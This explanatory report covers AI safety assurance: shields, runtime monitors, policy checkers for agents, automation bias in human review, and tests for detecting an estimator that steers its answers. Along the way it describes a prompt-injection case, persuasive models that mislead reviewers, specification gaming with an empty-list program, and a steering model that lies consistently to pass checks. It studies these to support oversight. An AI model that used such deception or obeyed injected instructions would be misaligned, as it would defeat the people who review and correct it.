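*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) uses the name "guaranteed safe AI" for designs that come with a quantitative safety guarantee. Each design needs a world model that describes how the AI's outputs affect the world, a specification, and a verifier. The verifier either proves that the AI meets the specification or gives an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. The AI can remain opaque because the verifier can check its outputs instead of the network that produced them.

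Each part can be stronger or weaker.

| Part | A weak version | A strong version |
|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can read | Models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited |
| Specification | Plain language, interpreted by an opaque AI | Formal statements whose every part people have audited |
| Verifier | Improvised tests | A proof, or a sound limit on the probability of failure |

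The guarantee covers only what happens in the world model, so a strong verifier can't make up for a weak model. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore require the model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification. If the specification is only that water stays below the top of the wall, the model needs to include the inflow and the gate. If the specification is that the reservoir harms nobody, the model also needs to include farms, drinking water, and drivers who might try to cross a flooded road.

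### Blocking an action before it is too late

A *shield* is a program that enforces a specification by blocking actions that could lead to a forbidden state. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes how to compute a shield in advance from the specification and a coarse model of the environment. It gives the example of a car heading towards a cliff. Braking at the edge would be too late, so the shield has to keep the car out of every state from which it can't stop in time.

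To find those states, the method treats the environment as an opponent in a game and works backwards from the forbidden outcome. Suppose the water can rise by at most 30 centimetres an hour, and the gate takes an hour to open, after which the water stops rising. When the operators order the gate open, the water must be at least 30 centimetres below the top of the wall, because it could rise that much while the gate opens. They can safely wait another hour before giving the order only if the water is at least 60 centimetres below the top now, because it could rise 30 centimetres while they wait.

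| Space below the top of the wall | What the shield allows |
|---|---|
| 60 cm or more | Leaving the gate shut, or ordering it open |
| 30 cm to just under 60 cm | Only ordering it open |
| Less than 30 cm | Too late to guarantee anything |

While there is plenty of space, a learned controller can choose either action, for instance to store water for the summer. The proof holds however engineers trained the controller. Alshiekh and colleagues describe two places to put the shield. It can give the controller a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can replace the controller's choice if that choice is unsafe.

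The guarantee fails if a storm raises the water by 50 centimetres an hour. With 60 centimetres of space, the shield would let the gate stay shut. An hour later only 10 centimetres would remain, and the water would pass the top before the gate opened. The operators could assume 50 centimetres an hour from the start, but then the gate could stay shut only with at least a metre of space, and the reservoir would store less water all year.

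### A simple controller in reserve

*Runtime assurance* lets a complex controller run a system while a monitor checks whether it is about to break a safety limit. If it is, a simple, verified controller takes over. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the classic version, called Simplex, and explains that the simple controller doesn't need to match the complex one's abilities. At the reservoir, it might only open the gate fully, wasting water that a learned planner would have saved. The learned planner would usually control the gate, but its commands would get through only while the monitor allowed them.

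*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a smoother version on a modified F-16 fighter jet. The system, called Guardrails, needs a model of how the aircraft moves, a safety limit, and a backup manoeuvre such as returning to level flight. It repeatedly calculates what would happen if the backup manoeuvre started now. If the aircraft could recover with a comfortable safety margin, the pilot's commands pass through unchanged. As the margin shrinks, Guardrails blends in more of the backup manoeuvre, until it overrides the pilot completely.

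In all 14 test scenarios, flown over five flights, the aircraft stayed within its limits on altitude, location and g-force, even when the pilot tried to break them. If these were independent random trials, 14 successes would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 19%, so most of the confidence has to come from the mathematics and the model of the aircraft. Guardrails supervised a human pilot in these flights rather than a learned controller, but this makes little difference to the proof because it covers any commands. The proof does depend on accurate measurements. At Taum Sauk, for example, a reserve controller that used the same loose sensors would also have let the water over the wall.

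### When a network does the measuring

Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, studied a simulated car in which two vision networks estimate the car's position in the lane and its distance to the car ahead. A controller uses these estimates to steer, accelerate and brake. The method starts from a controller that provably keeps the car safe if the estimates are perfect, but the car can become unsafe when rain, fog or other conditions make them wrong.

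Before the drive, the researchers use recorded examples to train another network, which takes an estimate and gives the range of true situations that could have produced it. During the drive, the controller acts on the riskiest situation in that range. For example, if the vision networks estimate that the car ahead is 20 metres away and the range is 14 to 23 metres, the car brakes as if the distance were 14 metres.

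Without the correction, the car broke a safety limit in 45 scenarios. The correction kept it safe in 33 of them (73%), and the car took only 2.8% longer on average to finish. Miao and colleagues suggest that the other 12 failed because the error ranges did not always contain the true situation. The proof about the controller therefore depended on the accuracy of those ranges, which came from another learned model. The researchers applied the correction to scenarios that had already gone wrong, so the 73% isn't a success rate for ordinary driving.

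In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) build a shield for the same problem. They use labelled data to estimate how often the network gives each output in each true state, with a margin for the limited number of examples. The shield then tracks a range of probabilities for the true state and permits an action only if the action is likely enough to be safe for every probability in that range.

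In their worked example, the system is in state 1 or state 2, and a certain action is safe only in state 1. At first, the probability of state 1 is between 0.4 and 0.6. The network then gives an output that occurs 70% to 90% of the time in state 1 and 20% to 40% of the time in state 2. The lowest possible probability of state 1 is now

(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.54,

and the highest is 0.87. A shield that requires a probability of 0.5 permits the action, and one that requires 0.6 blocks it.

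Conformal prediction would also give a margin, but its guarantee can fail when a new controller takes the system into states unlike those in the data. Scarbro and Mangal's error rates apply to each state separately, so they don't depend on how often the system visits each one, though they can still change with the weather. Their method also assumes an exact model of how the system moves, and the version with a proof was too slow for their largest test problems. A faster version handled larger problems, but without the same guarantee.

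Engineers also have to check how a rule behaves with the errors its inputs will contain. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) compares several settings of a controller that steers an aircraft along a runway by camera, under the worst errors within a stated range. One setting kept the aircraft on the runway. Another, which reacted strongly to sideways drift, overcorrected when the aircraft misjudged its position and steered it off the runway. In a simulation in *GUARDIAN* (2026), an attacker made such an aircraft break its safety limits by slightly changing its observations, although the system was provably safe from most starting positions in normal conditions.

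### Small errors over many decisions

Suppose the operators have proved that the reservoir is safe as long as every estimate is within its margin. If each estimate has at most a 0.0001 chance of falling outside its margin, the chance that at least one does over n decisions is at most n × 0.0001.

| Decisions | Limit on the chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 1 |

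A limit of 1 is no guarantee at all. A rule that makes a decision every hour would reach it in about 14 months.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a less severe formula. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe over n steps should stay safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 0.0001 and 10,000 steps, the formula gives about 0.37. But it requires the chance of an error to stay at or below ε even after a long run without one. If the estimator instead fails on exactly one randomly chosen day in 10,000, each day has a 0.0001 chance of being that day, yet a failure within the 10,000 days is certain. Unless the operators can rule out patterns like this, they have to use the simple sum.

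If an estimate falls outside its margin, the proof no longer applies, but a flood doesn't always follow. On a dry day, the error may do no harm. To keep the limit at 0.001 over 10,000 decisions, each estimate could have at most a one in ten million chance of falling outside its margin. Confirming that by testing alone would take about 30 million trials without a failure.

A reserve controller with its own water gauge may be cheaper. If it misses at most one bad estimate in 1,000, whatever the cause, the limit over 10,000 decisions falls from 1 to 0.001. This calculation fails if a single fault, such as a power cut, can disable both systems.

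The same addition applies to the error rates behind a shield. The aircraft system in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) sorts camera images into 15 states. Scarbro and Mangal's method would need 225 rates, one for each pair of true state and output. If each rate has a 0.0001 chance of lying outside its margin, the chance that at least one does is at most 0.0225. This doesn't include any risk that arises once the aircraft is moving.

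### Choosing from a fixed list of actions

A software agent acts by sending requests to other programs, such as a request to send an email or change a database. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) proposes that language models should never make sensitive requests directly. Instead, the model proposes an action from a finite list. Each action is typed, meaning its details must fit set fields, such as a recipient and a subject. A program with no language model in it checks the proposal against written policies and allows or denies it. If the action is allowed, another program, also without a language model, carries it out.

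In one example from Bhattarai and Vu, a research assistant reads a PDF containing a hidden instruction to email someone a private key. Even if the model is fooled and proposes the email, the checker denies it, because the key is labeled "confidential" and the policy forbids emailing confidential material without a separate release step. Bhattarai and Vu prove that if the checker works correctly and every action passes through it, nothing the model writes can trigger an action that is off the list or against the policy. Training a model to ignore hidden instructions can make such attacks less likely to succeed, but it can't provide that guarantee. The paper sets targets for how rarely the checker should block legitimate work, but reports no tests.

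Wu (2026) states a similar principle in *Never the Number*: a part of a system that can make things up may influence which action the system proposes, but never which action it executes. Wu developed the idea for a system that answered sales questions from a company database for about two years. A language model helped users phrase a question that matched one of a few thousand templates. The user confirmed the question, and fixed code then calculated the answer. Wu reports no accuracy figures for that system and describes extending the idea to actions as a hypothesis.

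The reservoir's gate rule would violate Wu's principle if taken literally, because the estimator can make up a number that determines whether the gate opens. The rule satisfies only a weaker version of the principle, in which the estimator can influence which permitted action the system executes but not which actions the system permits.

The checker can still allow a harmful action if the policy permits it. Suppose the list for the reservoir includes "set gate", with a position from 0 to 100. The checker rejects a position of 250, and it rejects a request to switch off the alarms, which isn't on the list. But if a forged gauge reading leads the model to estimate that the river is falling, the model may propose a position of 0 in the middle of a storm. The proposal is in the right form and the policy permits it, so the gate shuts. Bhattarai and Vu acknowledge that their design prevents unauthorized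 actions but not harm from authorized ones. To stop the gate from shutting, the operators would need a shield with its own source of information about the water.

Bhattarai and Vu expect some readers to find a fixed list of actions too restrictive. They reply that a company can add any action it has a legitimate use for, except unlimited free-form execution. Without that exception, a single entry such as "run this program" would let the model do almost anything. They take more seriously the objection that no general method can determine whether an arbitrary sequence of actions is safe. They reply that the checker only has to enforce policies that people have written, so people remain responsible for the quality of those policies.

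### ARIA's change of course

The largest test of these ideas was going to be Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its original plan, published in early 2024, was to show that leading AI models could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. This was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a verifiable "gatekeeper".

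ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview with David Dalrymple, then director of the Safeguarded AI programme, explains why the plan changed that November. The programme had intended to fund a team to develop specialized AI for this work. Shortly before applications closed, Dalrymple realized he would probably not select any of the applicants, because he now expected general models to acquire most of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA cancelled the competition and expanded its planned mathematical toolkit, originally meant for proving things about the control of physical systems, to cover software and hardware too. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between facilities such as power stations.

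By May 2026 the programme had a new director, Nora Ammann, and a new thesis. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that £18 million originally meant for training AI models has gone to the toolkit, and that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. The reasons for the change were the speed of AI progress and politics, and neither suggests that a gatekeeper can't work. But the programme no longer has the aim that would have tested the gatekeeper idea most directly.

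### Why specifications stay expensive

Ammann expects that as AI produces more of the proofs, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". In other words, a small program can check the proofs, but people still have to judge whether the specification and assumptions are right.

Proving software correct is clearly getting easier. A decade ago, a US military research programme showed that verified software could withstand determined attacks, even aboard a helicopter, but the effort grew steeply with the size of the software. In 2026 Anthropic reported, based on Claude's work on open-source libraries, that language models were making such proofs feasible on a much larger scale. AI is well suited to this task because a proof checker rejects any invalid proof, so a model can fail thousands of times and people need to keep only the proof that passes.

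A specification has no equivalent checker. Suppose a company asks an AI for a program that sorts a list, with a proof that the output is always in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list is never out of order. The company also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. Dalrymple pointed out in the interview that a model in training would find it harder to cheat a proof checker than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case. But if the specification has a gap, a model can still satisfy the checker with a program that returns an empty list.

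AI can help find such gaps. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having AI systems criticize a proposed specification or produce cases where two candidate specifications give different verdicts. The empty list is one such case. Someone still has to decide which verdict is right, and for many specifications this isn't a technical question. Farmers who need stored water and families who live below the dam may disagree about an acceptable chance of flooding. Ammann's thesis lists gathering and combining such preferences as one of the programme's open problems.

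### Whether real specifications and models can be good enough

Critics argue that these methods work for aircraft and sorting programs because engineers can describe them precisely, and that they can't do the same for the situations where advanced AI would be most dangerous. Seshia and colleagues favour verification but acknowledge much of this difficulty. They doubt that anyone could even list all the variables that matter for a self-driving car in rush-hour traffic. The usual solution is a cautious model that allows for more than could really happen, but in traffic this would produce so many false alarms that verification would be useless in practice.

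They propose finding assumptions that are sufficient for safety and that the system can check as it runs. At the reservoir, a gauge upstream could warn that the water is about to rise faster than 30 centimetres an hour, and the operators could open the gate early. This would make the shield much more trustworthy if the warning came in time. It wouldn't help with an assumption that nobody had thought to monitor, such as that there would be no landslide into the reservoir.

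Dalrymple and colleagues offer several replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. A world model can include its own uncertainty, so that a poor model gives a weak guarantee instead of a false one. It can also allow for a range of things a person might do, without predicting which. These are good replies, but they may bring back the problem of false alarms, because if the model allows for nearly anything, almost nothing will be approved, even if it is safe.

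They also argue that an AI is seriously dangerous only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, which would mean that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. This argument is less convincing because the AI's knowledge might be spread through a network that nobody can read, and an accurate model that people can't audit would provide only a weak guarantee. The AI also needs only one working plan to cause harm, while a guarantee has to cover everything it might do.

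Their most general reply is that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. That is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but it doesn't show that they will be accurate enough to support a failure rate as low as one in a million.

Specifications have a similar problem, because people disagree about what counts as harm. Engineers can substitute something easier to measure, but a system that searches hard for ways to satisfy the measure may find one that defeats the measure's purpose. For example, a system required to keep a town's flood gauge below a certain mark could divert the water into a village with no gauge. Song and colleagues conclude that current methods can't provide strong assurances about how the most advanced AI systems will behave.

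Dalrymple and colleagues recommend starting with narrower properties, such as a DNA synthesizer that provably can't make certain pathogens. That guarantee would be valuable and wouldn't require a definition of harm or a model of the economy. But biologists would have to supply the list of pathogens, and the proof wouldn't cover any they left out.

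## When a person makes the final choice

The main attraction of letting a model advise and a person decide, as in Karnofsky's tool AI, is that people can catch mistakes that no written rule anticipated. For example, a biologist who reviews each order for synthetic DNA might notice a dangerous sequence that is missing from the screening list. But the arrangement adds safety only if the person can recognize bad advice and rejects it.

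### What the reviewer has to get right

Suppose a model recommends gate settings at the reservoir, and 10 of every 100 recommendations are wrong. An engineer reviews them all and rejects 40% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones. The engineer stops 4 mistakes but rejects 4.5 good recommendations, so 10.5 decisions in 100 are wrong instead of 10. The review may still be worthwhile, because some mistakes do more harm than others. If following a wrong recommendation does 100 units of harm and rejecting a right one does 2, the review reduces the total harm from 1,000 units to 609.

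A better model makes the engineer's job harder. If only one recommendation in 100 is wrong and the rejection rates stay the same, more than nine in ten rejections are mistakes. An engineer who notices this might reasonably stop rejecting recommendations, even though the reviews still reduce the cost from 100 to about 70.

Over-reliance means accepting advice one should have rejected. An engineer who approves everything is in effect letting the model decide. Persuasion means the model's words change what the person believes or wants. An engineer who meant to open the gate might leave it shut after reading a confident account of a weakening storm. The engineer has thought about the question and made a choice, but from facts and arguments the model selected. In both cases, the model, which is the opaque part of the system, now controls the gate.

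### How often people follow wrong advice

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, a preregistered experiment from 2026, suggests that people can be poor at telling good AI advice from bad. The AI's advice was wrong in a quarter of the trials. Participants overrode it in 30.5% of all trials, rejecting right advice in 20.8% and wrong advice in 9.7%. They therefore rejected 28% of the right advice and 39% of the wrong advice. Their final answers were right at most 64% of the time, whereas following every recommendation would have made them right 75% of the time.

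Doctors also follow wrong advice, even after training in how to use AI. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, researchers gave six written cases to 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of such training. All the physicians could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, but the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations available to half of them. Those physicians scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the participants consulted the chatbot, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably larger.

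Experience only partly protects people from being misled by a wrong AI suggestion. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

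People also ignore good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through cases with or without a language model. The median scores were 76% with it and 74% without, a difference that chance could explain. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it.

These experiments used written cases or simulated advice, and doctors may behave differently with real patients. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a clinic trial of a chatbot that helped refer patients to specialists. Researchers looked for signs that doctors were adopting the model's assessments, but could hardly tell from the notes which doctors had received the chatbot's help. This is good evidence against wholesale copying in that clinic, but it doesn't show that the doctors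 would have caught a serious error.

### When the adviser argues its case

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of a model's arguments from simple deference to AI. Psychology students answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, rated their confidence in each answer, and then got advice on five of the questions. In the largest experiment, with 420 students, the last of these five was a question that the student had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%. The adviser always gave the wrong answer.

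Some students saw only a one-line message stating that answer, and 17% of them switched to it. Others discussed the question with GPT-4.5, which had instructions to persuade them, and 42% switched. The researchers also varied whether the adviser had been right or wrong on the four earlier questions, and whether students learned the correct answer after each one. Among students who had conversations, the shares who switched to the wrong answer were:

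| | Adviser right four times | Adviser wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Students learned the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Students did not learn them | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, students trusted an adviser about as much when it had always been wrong as when it had always been right. The gap between 38% and 48% could be chance. Feedback made them much more sceptical of the bad adviser, but it also made them trust an adviser with a good record too much. Two-thirds of the students then gave up a correct answer they had been almost sure of. A model could exploit this by giving honest advice on routine questions and false advice on one important question.

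Students also had trouble telling mistakes from deception. In another experiment, after an adviser had misled them four times, they rated it about as likely to have made errors as to have had instructions to mislead. This matters for oversight because operators who suspect honest errors might look for better data, while those who suspect deception should stop using the model.

GPT-4.5 was being used to persuade people, so the 42% indicates what a misleading adviser could achieve, not how often ordinary assistants mislead people. Training an adviser to be convincing may also have a drawback. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models with 76,977 people on 707 political issues, then checked 466,769 of the models' claims. Further training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and prompting up to 27%. A 51%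 increase would, for example, raise a 6-point effect on people's opinions to about 9 points.

Where these methods made the models more persuasive, they also made the models' claims less accurate. This doesn't show that people were persuaded by the false claims, since the models also gave more information. But a company that rewarded an AI adviser whenever people accepted its recommendations might unintentionally make the adviser less accurate.

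Warning people about persuasion may not protect them. In the shopping experiment in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), people picked a sponsored product 26.8% of the time when a chatbot only listed such products first. They picked one 55.5% of the time when the chatbot actively promoted them, even though the products were labeled "Sponsored" and the researchers had told participants to expect promotion.

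### Risk scores in court

Judges in many American courts see a computer-generated risk score when they decide whether to release a defendant before trial, but most can ignore it, and many do. Davis Vanguard's *Judges in NYC Overrule Pretrial Release Recommendations, Study Finds* (2025) reports that New York City judges followed recommendations for unconditional release about half the time in nonviolent felony cases and less than a third of the time in violent ones.

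Frequent overrides show that judges are making their own decisions, but they don't show that those decisions are better. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies judges' overrides in a large mid-Atlantic city. According to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), judges there overrode 12% of recommendations to release low-risk defendants and 54% of recommendations to detain high-risk ones.

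Lenient judges see more missed court dates and new arrests simply because they release more people. The researchers therefore compared each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants, starting with the lowest scores. They could estimate what detained defendants would have done because the court assigned judges to cases almost at random. On average, the judges' choices raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done better to choose their overrides at random.

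The remaining 10% beat the algorithm. In a survey, these judges gave more weight to things the score left out, such as mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail. The weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing an unrelated case in which somebody had been arrested for a serious violent offence while awaiting trial.

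A randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, had a different result. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compared 948 cases in which a judge saw a recommendation with 943 in which the judge did not. The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 30% of cases when the judge had not seen it and in 24.5% when the judge had. The recommendations had some influence, but they did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. Following them automatically would have been worse, partly because it would have imposed cash bail on too many people who would have stayed out of trouble.

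The judge and the score therefore have to be compared separately in each place, because the result depends on how good the score is and on what the judge knows that the score leaves out. A rule of always trusting one or the other doesn't fit both places.

The form of the advice can also matter. Kentucky courts that already had risk predictions began to receive recommendations based on them. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reports that this changed judges' bail decisions, although the predictions stayed the same. Whoever chose the cut-off between "release" and "set bail" therefore gained some influence over the outcome. Judges can also use a score to defend a choice rather than to make it. In interviews for *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), judges in four large courts described citing scores selectively to justify harsher treatment.

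### Caseworkers who caught the errors

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provided a rare test of whether people correct a model's errors in real use. Call workers there use a risk score from 1 to 20 to help decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, the software miscalculated some inputs, so the workers sometimes saw wrong scores.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova later recalculated the scores in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. The investigations also found real problems, and the agency then provided services in more than half of the underestimated cases, compared with 15% of the others in that range. Workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high, except near the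 top of the scale.

The workers could do this because they had heard the caller's account and could look up the original records, which were correct even when the score was wrong. They had also done the job before the score existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues don't know whether workers who had always had a score would do as well.

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) offers stronger evidence that people can work well with a score. In a trial with 4,681 children, teams of social workers could consult a risk score for a randomly chosen set of families. Children in those families had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated no more families overall and didn't simply choose those with the highest scores. The teams' notes suggest that the score summarized a family's history, so they could focus more on what had changed.

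The score predicted whether a child would go into foster care, which isn't the same as whether an investigation would help. A fixed rule would have based every decision on that prediction, whereas the workers could allow for the difference. Grimon and Mills estimate that the workers with the score did better than the score would have done alone. This estimate is less certain than the main result, because no case in the trial was decided by the score alone.

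Caseworkers in Douglas County, Colorado, made little visible use of a similar score. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyzed transcripts of team discussions about 207 reports. Teams saw the score for some of the reports, and the study found only two cases in which workers changed a decision because of a high score. Transcripts would miss some subtler effects, such as a score that led workers to examine a family's history more closely.

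### Which remedies have evidence behind them

**Asking for the person's judgement first.** Every student in the experiments by Jones and colleagues answered before getting advice, and many still switched to a wrong answer. No group skipped this step, so the results don't show how much it helped.

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that agreement with a model doesn't prove reliance on it, since the person may have reached the same answer independently. Suppose an engineer approves 95 of 100 recommendations. The model changed two decisions if the engineer's first judgement matched 93 of those 95, but 35 if it matched only 60. Operators can't tell these cases apart unless they record the first judgement.

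**Showing uncertainty.** The Douglas County software showed the chance of foster care at each score, from under 5% for low scores to 35% for the highest. Workers paid attention to extreme scores and ignored those in the middle, so showing a probability doesn't ensure that people will use it. The stated uncertainty also has to match the model's real errors, and it may not in unusual cases such as rare diseases.

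**Giving several options** did badly in a trial with 101 American radiologists, although it might be expected to encourage thought. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave the radiologists 20 cases with advice from GPT-4 in different forms.

| Form of the advice | Radiologists who gave the model's wrong diagnosis | Gain in accuracy over no advice |
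|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis | 25–31% | 5.0 points (could be chance) |
| Five diagnoses, most likely first | 63–80% | 2.5 points (could be chance) |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 30% | 12.2 points |

For the list, the first figure counts radiologists who gave its top diagnosis when that diagnosis was wrong. The model made different mistakes in each format, so the groups didn't see exactly the same errors. Still, the gap is large enough that a ranked list looks like a poor safeguard.

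The step-by-step reasoning did best, partly because the model was right more often in that format (80% of cases) than when it gave one diagnosis (75%). In the cases where every format was equally right or wrong, the reasoning had no significant benefit, although another analysis that adjusted for the model's errors still favoured it. Explanations have had mixed results in other papers too. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, richer interfaces changed how often people followed advice but didn't make them better at telling right advice from wrong. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that explanations can sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

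The evidence for **having a second model criticize the advice** is more indirect. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, students who were unsure of their own answer accepted false arguments about as often as true ones. If a second model only argued the other side, unsure people might choose whichever model was more persuasive. By contrast, students in two of the experiments had felt confident about the first question they discussed, and on that question they accepted true arguments 84% of the time and false ones 57%. A critic should therefore help most when it gives people something they can check, such as an upstream gauge reading that is twice the inflow the forecast assumed. It will help less if both models learned the same mistake from the same data.

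Prompt feedback has better support than any of these, since it sharply reduced trust in the consistently wrong adviser. But many decisions don't provide such feedback. A judge never learns whether a detained defendant would have come back to court, and a doctor who withholds treatment because of a low survival estimate may make the estimate come true.

### When the person is a real check

The Allegheny workers had their own source of information, and the better judges made good use of facts that the algorithm lacked. At the reservoir, an engineer with a separate gauge, an hour to think and the authority to refuse could catch a bad estimate. An engineer who sees only the model's summary and has ten seconds to approve it could do little more than guess. The model's output would then in practice determine the gate's position, though the engineer might still be legally responsible for it.

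An override rate doesn't distinguish these engineers. The first might reject almost no recommendations because the model is nearly always right, and the second might reject one in ten at random. Operators can learn more by planting errors, as airport security does when it adds images of weapons to X-rays of ordinary bags. They could insert 20 recommendations they know are wrong, with safeguards to keep these from reaching the gate, and count how many the engineer rejects. Some should come with a convincing explanation and follow a long run of good advice, because the students in Jones and colleagues' study did worst under those conditions. If the engineer approves most of the planted errors, the operators should assess the reservoir's safety as if the model controlled the gate directly.

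## Testing whether an estimator is steering

An engineer who approves nearly every recommendation lets the model control the gate, so the operators also need to test the model. Suppose it gives a 0.01 chance of a flood on days when the true chance is 0.05. The error could come from training on too few storms. It could also come from biased training data, if an irrigation company wrote most of the reports and played down the risk. Or the model could be steering, which means choosing answers for their effects, in this case to keep the gate shut.

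More storm records would correct the honest error and better sources would correct the bias, but neither would stop a model from steering. Comparing the forecasts with actual floods would show that the estimates are too low in all three cases, but not why. To find the cause, evaluators have to change one thing at a time and see whether the estimate changes.

### Checking that answers fit together

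Evaluators can test an estimator before outcomes are known by asking it related questions and checking that the answers are consistent. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) used ten consistency rules. One is that the probabilities of an event happening and not happening must add up to 1. They scored each violation by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. Among the language models they tested, the more consistent ones tended to be more accurate.

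Most inconsistencies are probably just mistakes. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) calls them "the rule rather than the exception", because models answer each question separately. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven recent models on a rule that matters for the Scientist AI design: a model's direct estimate should match the one calculated from its own answers about a hidden cause, such as whether a machine has a certain fault. The two estimates differed by an average of 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. In every model, larger gaps tended to come with less accurate answers. But the correct answers all lay between 0.1 and 0.9, so the results don't show how consistent the models are near the gate's threshold of 0.02.

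A steering model can pass this check by lying consistently. Suppose there is a 0.3 chance that the snow upstream is melting, and the true chance of a flood is 0.12 if it is and 0.02 if it isn't, or 0.05 overall. A model that divides both flood estimates by five gets

0.3 × 0.024 + 0.7 × 0.004 = 0.01.

These answers are fully consistent with each other, so evaluators could catch the lie only by checking one of the parts against records, for instance by counting how often floods followed melting snow.

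An estimator may also do well on the checks because it was trained on them. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes several experiments in which training made models more coherent. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a forecaster's answers to satisfy some of the rules, the forecaster did better on those rules but not on others, and its accuracy didn't improve. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), training a small model to forecast reduced violations by 15% overall, but violations of the rule about an event and its opposite rose by 46%.

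### Rewording and translating the question

An honest answer shouldn't depend on the wording of the question. Potash asked some questions in three wordings to separate random variation from lasting inconsistency. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap between their direct and calculated estimates. GLM's gaps mostly changed with the wording, so averaging several answers would reduce them. Gemini's gaps were more likely to persist across wordings, and asking again would not remove those.

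An error that survives rewording could still come from bias in the training data, which translating the question may help identify. If the irrigation company publishes in English and the villagers complain about floods in Spanish, a model that answers 0.01 in English and 0.04 in Spanish has probably picked up its sources' biases. But this test would miss a bias found in both languages, and a steering model could give the same false answer in each. Consistency in one respect also doesn't rule out bias in another. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) tested five language models from 2026 as judges and found that the position of an answer had little effect on their verdicts, but sentiment had a large one.

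### Changing what the answer is for

A more direct test keeps the facts the same and changes the stated use of the answer. *Context Over Content* (2026) did this with three AI judges that rated whether responses were safe. Some prompts mentioned consequences such as retraining or decommissioning. In 58 of 72 comparisons, the judges became more lenient or didn't change. The paper puts the probability of this happening by chance at less than one in a thousand, but it counts "no change" as lenient, so the evidence is weaker than that. It suggests that any mention of consequences might make a model avoid conflict, or that training to be helpful might have taught leniency when the stakes are high. Neither explanation requires the judge to have a goal about what happens afterwards.

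To test whether a model changes its estimate when told how the estimate will be used, evaluators need a control that replaces the stated use with irrelevant text of similar length and tone. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026), even neutral distractors changed the probability that GPT-4.1 gave to the verdict "good" by an average of 10.7%. A change suggests steering only if the stated use moves the estimate by more than the irrelevant text does, and in a direction that would serve some aim.

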